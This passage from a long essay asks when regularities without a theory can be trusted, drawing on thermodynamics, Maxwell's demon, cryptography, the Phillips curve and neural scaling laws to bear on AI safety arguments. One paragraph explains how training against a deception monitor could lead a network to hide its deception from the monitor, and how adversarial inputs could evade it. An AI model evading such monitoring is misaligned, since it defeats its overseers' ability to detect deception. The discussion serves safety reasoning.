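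The caloric theory did mislead Carnot elsewhere. De Oliveira shows that he used it to deduce that the heat capacity of a gas, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, grows as the gas expands. This is false for an ideal gas. The limit survived because it depended mostly on the impossibility of perpetual motion and very little on what heat was.

### Building without atoms

Thermodynamics could also predict what would happen under new conditions, even before Clausius repaired it. In 1849 James Thomson, William's brother, noticed that water expands as it freezes and can push a piston. If water froze at 0 °C whatever the pressure, an engine could get work out of freezing it without any difference in temperature. That would contradict the theory, so water under pressure must freeze at a slightly lower temperature. He calculated a drop of about 0.0075 °C for each extra atmosphere. Nobody had observed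 the effect before William measured it the next year, and his result was within a few per cent of the prediction.

Engineers relied on thermodynamics too, at a time when many leading scientists still doubted that atoms were real. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could. He had to compromise on the design, but in 1897 his engine turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's heat into work, well above what steam engines of the time achieved.

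So a regularity without a microscopic explanation could be exact and general enough to build on safely. That safety was limited, because Carnot's formula gives the maximum work an engine can do but can't be used to predict how close a particular design will come to it, or whether its boiler will burst.

### Which kind of theory does a safety argument need?

In *What Is The Theory Of Relativity?* (1919), an article for The Times, Albert Einstein described the difference between thermodynamics and theories about molecules. He called most theories in physics constructive, meaning that they build up complicated things from simpler parts that the theorist assumes. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, explains pressure and heat by the motion of molecules. A principle theory starts from a general fact that people have found by experience, and derives conditions that every process must meet.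 Thermodynamics is a principle theory that starts from the impossibility of perpetual motion. Einstein thought constructive theories had the advantages of "completeness, adaptability, and clearness", and principle theories those of "logical perfection and security of the foundations".

He added that when people say they understand something, they mean they have a constructive theory of it. Brown and Pooley, in *Minkowski space-time*, likewise report that he thought constructive theories explained more. Weinstein (2025), in *Einstein Was Not a Flat Physicalist*, criticises Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker for treating principle theories as surface summaries and the theory of the smallest parts as the only account of what is real. Weinstein reads Einstein as meaning the two kinds of theory to work together, with the principles limiting which constructive theories are worth considering. *Quantum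 theory is not only about information* (2018) also takes the distinction to be about method, and not directly about explanation or causes.

A safety argument usually has to establish that something will not happen, and principle theories are good at this. An engineer in 1860 could reject plans for an engine with 30 per cent efficiency between 373 K and 293 K without studying the mechanism. Representational convergence could support an argument like this if someone established a similar prohibition, for example that no network can predict people well without a concept of deception that humans would recognise. Similarity scores do not establish such a prohibition, because an average score only describes what usually happens.

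The conclusions of a principle theory, though, are only as reliable as the fact it starts from, and nothing in thermodynamics indicated that the second law would need correcting under some conditions. Physicists had to reason about molecules to find those conditions.

### Entropy becomes a count

In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with the number of ways in which molecules can be arranged. In modern notation his formula is

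S = k ln W

where S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements that look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a very small constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. It gives the same answer as Clausius's definition for a gas that expands to twice its volume:

1. Each of the N molecules now has twice as much room, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 2ᴺ.
2. By Boltzmann's formula, the entropy rises by k ln 2ᴺ, which is Nk ln 2.
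3. If the gas expands slowly and stays at temperature T, it takes in heat equal to NkT ln 2.
4. Clausius's method is to divide this heat by T, which also gives Nk ln 2.

The second law then becomes a statement about probability. If 10 molecules move freely in a box, all of them will be in the left half about once in every 1,024 observations. With 100 molecules, there is only one arrangement with all of them on the left, but about 10²⁹ with exactly 50 in each half. Air could in principle gather in one half of a room, but it has so many more ways of being spread out that nobody will ever see this happen.

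Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards, so for every motion of the molecules that raises entropy, a reversed motion lowers it. Boltzmann replied that the starting positions and speeds needed for the reversed motion are extremely rare. This answer works for the future, but the same reasoning implies that entropy was probably higher in the past too, which contradicts memory and every record. As Weinstein recounts, physicists deal with this by assuming that the universe began with very low entropy, which is called the Past Hypothesis. The explanation of the second law therefore rests partly on a fact that statistical mechanics does not explain.

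Counting also gives the size of the exceptions. If N molecules move independently, the left half of the box contains N/2 of them on average, and the number typically varies by about (√N)/2, which is a fraction 1/√N of the average. For N = 100, the left half contains about 50 molecules, give or take 5, or 10 per cent. For N = 10²², roughly the number of molecules in 0.4 litres of air, the variation is one part in a hundred billion. Thermodynamics looks exact because every engine contains so many molecules that the relative variation is tiny.

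In 1902 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs put such calculations in a general form. He imagined a vast collection of copies of one system, each with its molecules in a different state, and calculated the average of a quantity such as energy and how much the copies would vary around it. He found that for ordinary bodies this variation was too small to notice.

The 1/√N rule holds only when molecules in different places are nearly independent. Near a fluid's critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the positions of distant molecules are correlated, and density varies enough to turn a clear fluid milky.

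### Exceptions under the microscope

Einstein looked for a system small enough for the variations to be visible. In 1827, three years after Carnot's book, the botanist Robert Brown had seen tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water without ever coming to rest. In 1905 Einstein explained such motion as the effect of water molecules hitting a particle unevenly from different sides, and predicted how far it would wander. Along any one direction, the average squared distance after a time t is

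2kTt/(6πηr)

where η is the viscosity of the water and r is the particle's radius. A particle one micrometre across in water at 20 °C should typically move about 0.9 micrometres in a second. In a hundred seconds it should move only about 9, because the distance grows with the square root of the time.

The French physicist Jean Perrin began testing this in 1908 with grains of gamboge, a yellow resin. He sorted them by size, marked the positions of single grains at regular intervals, and found that they spread out as Einstein had predicted. He also used the formula to calculate the number of molecules in a mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance. He got roughly 7 × 10²³; the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. He got a similar figure by a separate method, counting the grains at different heights in still water to see how they thinned out. Such agreement persuaded most of the remaining sceptics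 that atoms existed.

When a grain suspended in water happens to drift upwards, heat from water at a single temperature has lifted a weight, which Carnot's limit rules out for an engine. Einstein noted in 1905 that if his prediction was right, thermodynamics could not be exactly valid even for bodies large enough to see under a microscope. By then people had been watching this motion for nearly eighty years, but hardly anyone had recognised it as an exception to thermodynamics.

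Einstein's formula has limits too. Over very short times, a particle's motion is not completely random, because the particle has momentum and the fluid it pushes aside acts back on it. Researchers knew this from theory before they measured it for single particles held in a laser beam, as the University of Texas reported in *New laser technique measures Brownian motion of a single particle* (2005).

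### Why diamond broke the rule

The first underlying theory for solids got a limit wrong. In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit found that a mole of almost any solid element takes about the same heat, 25 joules, to warm by one degree. Chemists used this rule to settle disputes about atomic weights, although they knew of exceptions such as diamond, which takes only about 6 joules at room temperature.

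Boltzmann derived the rule from the motion of atoms. An atom in a solid vibrates in three directions, each with an average energy of kT, so each atom has an average energy of 3kT. Warming a mole by one degree should therefore take 3k times 6.02 × 10²³, or 24.9 joules. This derivation gives the same answer for every solid element at every temperature, so diamond, already an exception to a rule of thumb, now contradicted the theory too. In the 1870s Heinrich Weber found that diamond's heat capacity rises towards the usual value when it is very hot, which the theory could not explain either.

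Einstein resolved this in 1907 by using the new quantum theory. An atom that vibrates with frequency f can take up energy only in steps of size hf, where h is a fixed number called Planck's constant. The carbon atoms in diamond are light and stiffly bound, so they vibrate fast and the steps are large. At room temperature most of the vibrations don't have the energy for even one step, and they take up little heat. The heat capacity of a mole in joules per degree becomes

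24.9 × x²eˣ/(eˣ − 1)², with x = hf/kT

For diamond at 25 °C, x is about 4.4 and the formula gives 6.0. For lead, whose heavy atoms vibrate slowly, x is about 0.3 and the formula gives nearly 25. Einstein chose diamond's frequency to fit Weber's data, but that single number reproduced the whole rise in heat capacity with temperature. The formula also showed that Dulong and Petit's rule holds when kT is well above hf, so every solid must deviate from it when cold enough. Walther Nernst's laboratory confirmed this over the next few years for solids that obey the rule at room temperature. At the lowest temperatures the measured values fell more slowly than Einstein's curve, and in 1912 Peter Debye corrected the formula by treating the atoms as vibrating together.

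So a theory that derives a regularity can still be wrong about where the regularity fails. The episode also supports Weinstein's reading of Einstein, because Carnot's limit needed no change when physicists replaced caloric with moving atoms, or when they later replaced the mechanics of those atoms.

### A bead that ran backwards

Boltzmann already knew that the second law would stop being valid for bodies containing only a few molecules. A precise formula for the exceptions took another century. In 1993 Denis Evans and colleagues published the first version of the fluctuation theorem, which compares how often a small system produces a certain amount of entropy with how often it consumes the same amount:

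(probability of producing A)/(probability of consuming A) = eᴬ

Here A is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. Producing one unit is 2.7 times as likely as consuming one, and producing ten is about 22,000 times as likely as consuming ten. A machine at room temperature that turns a thousandth of a joule of work into heat produces about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ units, so nobody will ever see it turn that much heat back into work.

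G. M. Wang, Evans and colleagues at the Australian National University tested the theorem in 2002. They put about a hundred latex beads, each 6.3 micrometres across, into a small cell of water and held one in an optical trap, a focused laser beam that pulls a bead towards its brightest point. They then moved the cell so that the trap dragged the bead through the water, and recorded the bead's position a thousand times a second. They did this 540 times, for up to ten seconds each. Science News, in *Law and Disorder*, compared the set-up to pulling a toy submarine on a rope. The submarine normally lags behind the person pulling it, but the bead sometimes got ahead of the laser because water molecules happened to push it forwards. In some runs these random pushes did more work than the trap, and those runs consumed entropy.

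Such runs were common over a tenth of a second and rarer over longer periods. *Small systems defy second law*, a Physics World report, put the upper limit at two seconds, and *Experimental study of the fluctuation theorem in a nonequilibrium steady state* (Wang, Reid and colleagues, 2005) put it at two to three seconds. This is a long time for a bead that contains roughly ten trillion atoms.

The 2002 data confirmed only a summed form of the theorem, which predicts the overall ratio of entropy-consuming runs to entropy-producing ones. Carberry, Reid and colleagues (2004), in *Fluctuations and Irreversibility*, tested the formula itself. In each of 3,300 runs, they let a bead settle in a weak trap, suddenly more than doubled the trap's strength, and followed the bead as it moved to its new range of positions. After two thousandths of a second, about as many runs had gone backwards as forwards,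 and later the forward runs dominated. The theorem predicts that the logarithm of the ratio between matching forward and backward runs rises in proportion to A, with a slope of 1. They measured a slope of 0.98, give or take 0.04.

Physicists dispute whether any of this violated the second law. *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"* argues that the law concerns average entropy production, which was positive, so the experiment confirmed it. Tasaki, Terasaki and Monnai, in another comment, add that the bead does no net work. In their account, a run consumes entropy simply because the bead happened to be on the forward side of the trap when the dragging began. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that, according to the theorem, average entropy production is never negative for a system of any size over any length of time. The disagreement is therefore mostly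 about what the second law means. Clausius stated it without averages, and nobody had reason to add them until there was a theory of molecules.

### Which guarantees were new?

The largest gain from statistical mechanics was knowing where thermodynamics stops holding. Thermodynamics gave engineers an exact limit on a machine's performance, but it didn't show that a small enough machine could exceed that limit on single runs. Statistical mechanics let people calculate how large these exceptions would be and how quickly they would fade as the machine got larger or ran longer. They could do this before anyone built machines small enough for it to matter. Debra Searles, one of the 2002 team, told Science News that nanomachines might sometimes run backwards.

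This supports the claim that people need an underlying theory to predict where a pattern will fail, but less strongly than it may seem. People discovered that diamond was an exception by measuring it, and the first theory of heat capacities would have led them to deny it.

The ability to predict what happens under new conditions was only partly new, since James Thomson had predicted the effect of pressure on ice without knowing about molecules. But thermodynamics relates measured quantities to one another and usually cannot predict their values. It could not have predicted diamond's 6 joules or the wandering of Perrin's grains. Facebook AI (2021), which compares today's neural networks to steam engines before thermodynamics, credits the principles of heat engines with rapid improvements in engines. The paper credits statistical mechanics mostly with helping people understand atoms, quantum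 mechanics and eventually the transistor.

From the start, the second law held up against people trying to break it with ordinary machinery. Inventors had tried so persistently to build perpetual motion machines that the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining their proposals in 1775, and Carnot used this record of failure as a premise. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell used an imaginary demon to raise the harder question of whether the law would also hold against someone who could handle molecules one at a time.

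## Can a theory protect a regularity from someone trying to break it?

People were trying to break the laws of thermodynamics long before anyone had written them down. Most designs for perpetual motion machines would produce energy from nothing, which the first law, the conservation of energy, forbids. Others would turn heat from their surroundings into work without needing anything colder, which the second law forbids. A working machine of either kind would have made its inventor rich, so the inventors' failures are evidence that these laws hold even when people look for exceptions.

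### Failed wheels and a fraudulent one

In the twelfth century the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II proposed a wheel that would never stop turning because weights on its rim would shift as it moved. Europeans tried similar designs for centuries. According to *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013), the persistent failures eventually made scientists suspect that nature forbids such machines. Some used this impossibility as a premise. About 250 years before physicists established the conservation of energy, the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin correctly worked out the forces on weights on a slope by assuming that gravity alone could not keep a machine going forever.

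In 1775 the French Academy acted on this confidence by voting to examine no more manuscripts on squaring the circle, trisecting angles or perpetual motion. It had received more than three hundred on squaring the circle since 1686. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, traces the decision to a manuscript by a duke's valet, who thought he had squared the circle by showing that π is 256/81. In its published statement, the Academy argued from mechanics that perpetual motion is impossible because a force can only produce an effect equal to its cause, but in 1775 this principle was closer to a summary of experience than a derivation. The Academy was still right, and mathematicians later proved that nobody can square the circle or trisect every angle with ruler and compasses.

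Experience gave less protection against a cheat. In the 1710s a German inventor who called himself Orffyreus exhibited wheels that seemed to turn forever. Gottfried Leibniz recommended a test under guard, and in 1717–18 the ruler of Hesse-Kassel had a wheel twelve feet across sealed in a room for several weeks. It was turning rapidly when the room was reopened. In 1727 the inventor's maid revealed that she and others in the household had turned the wheels from the next room.

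One of the people he fooled, the Dutch professor Willem 's Gravesande, had a theory that made perpetual motion look possible. He thought a falling weight's capacity to do work was proportional to its speed. A weight that falls four feet ends up only twice as fast as one that falls one foot, so by this reasoning lifting it four feet should take two units, while four one-foot falls would supply four, leaving two units over each time. He then dropped weights into wax and clay, found the capacity was proportional to the square of the speed, and withdrew the argument. But he still believed in the wheel, and decided it must use a new force of nature.

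John Desaguliers, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, had a better theory and did not need to look inside the wheel. A machine driven only by gravity must keep lowering its centre of mass, but the weights on a wheel return to their starting height with every turn. This argument assumes that nothing except gravity drives the wheel, so anyone who accepted the argument and still saw the wheel turning knew to look for a hidden source of power.

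### A demon at the door

Maxwell's demon breaks the second law by controlling a small door in a wall between two halves of a box of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other until one side is hot and the other cold. An ordinary engine can then run on the temperature difference. According to *Demon not compute*, Maxwell wanted to show that people could reverse the second law if they could get at individual molecules. He did not see this as a threat to the law, but it would make the law depend on a human limitation that might be temporary.

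The physicist Marian Smoluchowski showed in 1912 why a simple mechanical demon fails. A one-way trapdoor light enough for a molecule to push open would also jiggle from its own heat, and would let molecules back through. A demon that observes the molecules and then decides what to do is harder to rule out. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced it to an engine with a single molecule:

1. Put one molecule in a box at temperature T and slide a partition into the middle.
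2. Find out which half contains the molecule.
3. Let the partition move like a piston. The molecule pushes it into the empty half and lifts a weight, doing work equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat.
4. Take the partition out and start again.

At room temperature kT ln 2 is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but the engine can repeat the cycle forever. Szilard reasoned that if the second law is true, the demon must produce at least as much entropy as the engine removes. He thought the demon produced this entropy in step 2, when it makes the measurement.

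Rolf Landauer of IBM argued in 1961 that erasing information generates heat. His colleague Charles Bennett explains the reasoning in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. A computer and its surroundings together obey reversible laws, so two different states of the whole never become the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two states of the memory become one. The lost difference must therefore show up elsewhere, usually as heat in the surroundings. Landauer's principle says that this heat is at least kT ln 2 for a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

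In 1982 Bennett applied this to the demon. He argued that a measurement need not produce any entropy overall, but that the demon has to remember the result. To repeat the cycle, it must clear its memory, which takes at least as much work as the engine gained. A demon with a large blank memory can put off clearing it until it is full.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's principle in 2012. A laser held a glass bead two micrometres across in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. They lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again, so that the bead nearly always ended up in the same trap wherever it had started. The process gave off less heat the more slowly they ran it, and the average levelled off close to kT ln 2. Single runs could give off less, as expected for a system small enough to show the exceptions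 that the fluctuation theorem describes.

### Does the defence assume what it defends?

Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, object that these replies do nothing to protect the second law. If the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, the second law already applies to the pair, without any appeal to information. If they don't, someone must give an independent reason why measuring or erasing produces entropy, and Earman and Norton find no adequate one in the literature. *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* more bluntly calls the argument circular, since Landauer derived his principle by assuming the second law.

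Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, considers this the best of the objections. He grants that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it still explains where a demon's scheme goes wrong. His example is a demon proposed by Earman and Norton, which runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The second program ends by changing a memory bit from "right" back to "left". The bit is certain to be "right" at that point, so this step is reversible by itself and should dissipate no heat. Bennett replies that both programs then return to the same first instruction, which merges two paths into one and dissipates as much heat as erasing a bit.

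Another answer is to check how much heat erasing a bit releases without assuming the second law. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) points out that erasure is a physical process like any other, so physicists can use mechanics to test whether it could break the law. If a process this simple did break it, violations would probably be everywhere. That is a good reason to expect the demon to fail, but not a proof. Bérut's experiment also supports this expectation, although it tested one kind of memory and a demon could use another.

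In *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon*, Norton argues against the demon without appealing to information. A gas in equilibrium can be in any of an enormous range of states, and the demon must steer almost all of them into the much smaller range in which one side is hot and the other cold. According to Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, a set of possible states can change shape over time, but its volume stays the same. This volume is measured in an abstract space with a dimension for every position and momentum coordinate. A demon that ends each cycle in the state it began in therefore can't steer almost all of the gas's states into the smaller range, whatever the demon is made of and however clever it is.

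This protects the second law much better than the Academy's experience did, because it covers machines that nobody has thought of yet. But it holds only if the volume of states cannot shrink. Earman and Norton describe a model world, devised by P. A. Skordos in 1993, in which energy is conserved and motion is reversible but that volume can shrink. A plain membrane in that world acts as a successful demon and could drive a perpetual motion machine. As far as anyone knows, our world does not work like this. Physicists still disagree about which argument against the demon is best, and Kastner (2026), in *Maxwell's Demon*, prefers one based on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

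### The cipher that nobody was known to have broken

Codebreakers who succeed usually want to keep it secret, whereas an inventor with a working perpetual motion machine would want everyone to know. Many years without a known break are therefore much weaker evidence that a code is secure than many years without a known machine are that perpetual motion is impossible.

For about three centuries, many people thought the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable. Its user shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. With the keyword SUN the shifts are 18, 20 and 13 places, over and over, so the word "the" becomes LBR if its first letter falls under the S. An E can become W, Y or R depending on its place in the message, which defeats a codebreaker who simply looks for the commonest letter. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski, a retired Prussian officer, published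 a general way of breaking it:

1. Look for groups of letters that occur more than once, such as LBR. They usually come from the same word under the same part of the keyword.
2. Measure the distances between the repeats, which should be multiples of the keyword's length. Repeats 12 and 21 letters apart suggest a keyword of three letters.
3. Take every third letter. These letters all have the same shift, so the commonest of them probably stands for E.

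The English mathematician Charles Babbage had broken such ciphers by 1854 but did not publish his method, so anyone who judged the cipher by its public record would have kept trusting it for another nine years. The Confederate army still used the cipher in the American Civil War, and the Union often read the messages.

### Perfect secrecy, with conditions

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that one cipher is completely secure against eavesdroppers. It is called the one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length, and never uses that key again. Shannon defined perfect secrecy as follows: for every message M and every ciphertext C,

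P(M given C) = P(M)

In words, someone who intercepts the ciphertext learns nothing about which message it contains.

Suppose a general will send either "attack" (1) or "retreat" (0), and the enemy already thinks "attack" has a 70 per cent probability. The key is a single bit chosen by flipping a fair coin. The ciphertext is 1 if the message and the key differ, and 0 if they are the same.

| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
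|---|---|---|---|
| attack (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| attack (1) | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| retreat (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| retreat (0) | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

If the enemy intercepts a 1, the probability of "attack" is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15), which is still 70 per cent. It is the same for a 0. A faster computer or a cleverer codebreaker makes no difference, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message.

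The guarantee weakens when a condition fails. If 60 per cent of coin tosses give a 1, the probability of "attack" becomes 78 per cent after a 0 and 61 per cent after a 1. If the general uses the same key bit for two messages, the enemy can compare the two ciphertexts and tell whether the messages were the same. The theorem also covers only secrecy. A messenger who flips the ciphertext bit changes "attack" to "retreat", or the reverse, without knowing which was sent.

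Soviet intelligence used one-time pads during the Second World War. In early 1942, the pads' makers printed thousands of pages twice, and the officials who received them could not tell that they were duplicates. American codebreakers noticed the repeated keys in 1943. In a project later named Venona, they eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages, some of which helped to expose spies in the atomic bomb programme. Shannon's theorem was never in doubt, and most of the traffic, for which the codebreakers had no duplicated pages, remains unread.

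### Security that rests on unsolved problems

Two strangers on the internet can't meet beforehand to exchange a pad as long as everything they will ever send. They use public-key systems instead, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. The best-known system, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product seems to be very hard.

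Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. Theorems about ciphers that rely on such problems usually have the form "if this problem is hard, then the cipher is secure". In 1979, for example, Michael Rabin proved that anyone with a general method of reading messages in a cipher he had designed could also factor the large number it relies on. This is useful because a cryptographer can study one clear mathematical problem instead of countless possible attacks on the cipher. But people still believe the problem is hard because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed.

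On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they described no immediate threat to the public. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed"; more capable attackers found them. A cipher's record of survival therefore has a domain of validity too, which is limited to attackers about as capable as those who have already tried.

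The companies are moving their own systems to the US government's post-quantum standards, which are ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses, but nobody has proved that their underlying problems are hard either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers, though it affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that anyone can check an attack like this by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. No program can show that a cipher is safe. Instead, according to the joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

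### Correlations that fail when people use them

Nobody has to attack an economic regularity for it to fail. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment in Britain with the growth of wages over almost a century. He fitted a curve to the years 1861 to 1913:

w = 9.638 × u⁻¹·³⁹⁴ − 0.9

Here u is the unemployment rate and w is the yearly growth of wages, both in per cent. At 5.5 per cent unemployment, wages stay level, and at 2.5 per cent they rise by about 1.8 per cent a year. Later data, up to 1957, lay fairly close to the same curve. Two years after Phillips, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and called it a menu of choices between unemployment and inflation, though they warned that the curve might shift.

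In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman explained why it would. Workers care about what their wages will buy, so they ask for more when they expect prices to rise. In a simple version of their theory,

inflation = expected inflation + b × (u* − u)

where b is a positive number and u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady. Suppose u* is 5 per cent, b is 1, and people expect whatever inflation they saw last year. A government that holds unemployment at 4 per cent gets 1 per cent inflation in the first year, as the old curve would suggest. But then people expect 1 per cent, so the second year brings 2 per cent, the third brings 3, and so on.

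The United States had 3.5 per cent unemployment and about 5.5 per cent inflation in 1969. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation about 9 per cent, a combination inconsistent with the old curve. A jump in the price of oil was partly to blame, and the historian of economics James Forder doubts the usual story that governments had been deliberately accepting inflation to get more jobs. Still, Phelps and Friedman had predicted how the pattern would fail from a theory of what people want and expect.

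Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made a more general point in 1975 after several statistical relationships between money and interest rates had broken down. He wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", which is now called Goodhart's law. Robert Lucas gave a reason for it in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. The numbers in an economic model partly reflect how people responded to past policies. A new policy gives people reasons to behave differently, so the old numbers may be wrong when a government wants to use them. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

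This did not always work. In 1999 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested some of the newer models, which took account of people's expectations, and found that they could be less stable than older models that simply fitted past data. A theory of why a pattern shifts is useful only if it correctly identifies what stays fixed.

### Testing a regularity by interfering with it

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed a way to tell which regularities people can use to control things. An intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. A relationship is invariant under that intervention if it still holds afterwards. For example, a falling barometer reliably comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause a storm. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so that relationship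 passes the test.

Invariance is a matter of degree. Hooke's law holds when we add small weights to a spring but fails when we add large ones. The Phillips curve is a less clear case. A government that spends more to reduce unemployment also changes what people expect, so a strict reader could deny that this is a clean intervention. But it is the intervention that governments can actually make, and the relationship broke down when they made it.

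Researchers can apply Woodward's test without a theory. Someone who wants to use representational convergence now can reasonably answer that researchers, unlike astronomers, can intervene on what they study. They can change a network's data, design or internal numbers and see whether the similarity remains. The results would be better evidence than any number of scores from undisturbed networks, but they would cover only the interventions that researchers had tried, and an opponent could choose a different one.

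### Conditions that an opponent can change

A theory helps a defender by replacing an endless list of possible attacks with a short list of conditions to check. A spy agency that understands Shannon's theorem can stop worrying about how skilled the enemy's mathematicians are and inspect how its one-time pads are printed. Users of the Vigenère cipher had no such list, so they could only wait to hear that someone had broken it, and anyone who had would keep that secret.

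The defender's safety then depends on who controls the conditions. No inventor can change the laws of mechanics, which is the main reason no one has broken the second law. A hurried printer can ruin a one-time pad without its users noticing. No one can change how hard factoring is, but we don't know whether it is hard. Expected inflation is probably the worst condition to depend on, because the policy that relies on it also changes it.

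Convergence seems likely to depend on the training data, designs and objectives that today's networks share, and developers routinely change these. Suppose a developer monitors a network's internal concept of deception and trains the network until the monitor stops raising alarms. The network might become honest, or it might come to represent deception in a form the monitor misses, an example of Goodhart's law. An outsider could also search for adversarial inputs that the monitor fails to detect. A developer with a theory of convergence could work out which of these changes are dangerous, rather than having to retest the monitor for every new training method.

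## What has relying on unexplained neural scaling laws shown?

Training a large language model costs so much that developers can usually afford to do it only once, so they want to know beforehand how good the model will be. Since 2020 they have used scaling laws to estimate this. These laws resemble Kepler's more closely than representational convergence does, because they make numerical predictions. Companies also spent heavily relying on them while nobody could explain why they held, so we can look at how that reliance turned out.

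### The formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss measures how far off these probabilities are. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3.

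A scaling law relates the loss L to the amount x of some resource, such as training text:

L = L∞ + A/xᵅ

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large x became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the loss above L∞, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as x grows. Multiplying x by ten multiplies that part by 10⁻ᵅ.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. For a training text of D tokens, they found

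L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)⁰·⁰⁹⁵

They left out the floor because their models showed no sign of approaching one. The formula gives a loss of 2.61 with 2.2 billion tokens and 2.10 with 22 billion, which is about 20 per cent lower because 10⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁵ is 0.80. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 7 to 12 per cent. Another tenfold increase in text would lower the loss to 1.69. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text.

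The exponent depends partly on how people fit the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make the fitted exponent less than half its proper value. The exponent can also change with experimental conditions, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a "local empirical model".

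### Two rules for spending a computing budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so the same amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C⁰·⁷³, which means the amount of text grows as C⁰·²⁷. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text.

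"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no solid theory for any of its laws. It compared them to thermodynamics and expressed hope that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underneath. Without a theory, it said, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". The paper still identified one limit by comparing two of its own formulas. At very large computing budgets, the law for computing power predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed for the amount of text used. The two predictions crossed near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of the laws had to fail by that point.

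Developers mostly followed the advice to put extra computing power into size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla came from a different rule. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate how best to split a compute budget between model size and training text. Their exponents for model size were between 0.46 and 0.50, so the model and the text should grow in about equal proportion. If the budget grows a thousandfold, the first rule's exponent of 0.73 makes the model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.5 makes it 32 times larger.

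To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 per cent of the answers right and Gopher got 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects.

So for about two years, developers used some of the field's largest computing budgets inefficiently. By the new estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about twelve times as much text. The oversized models also needed more computation to run. Gopher uses about four times as much as Chinchilla for each token it generates. Nobody could have noticed the mistake from these models alone, because larger models kept doing better, as the law predicted. It took a model that broke the rule to show how much better they could have been.

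### Why the first rule was wrong

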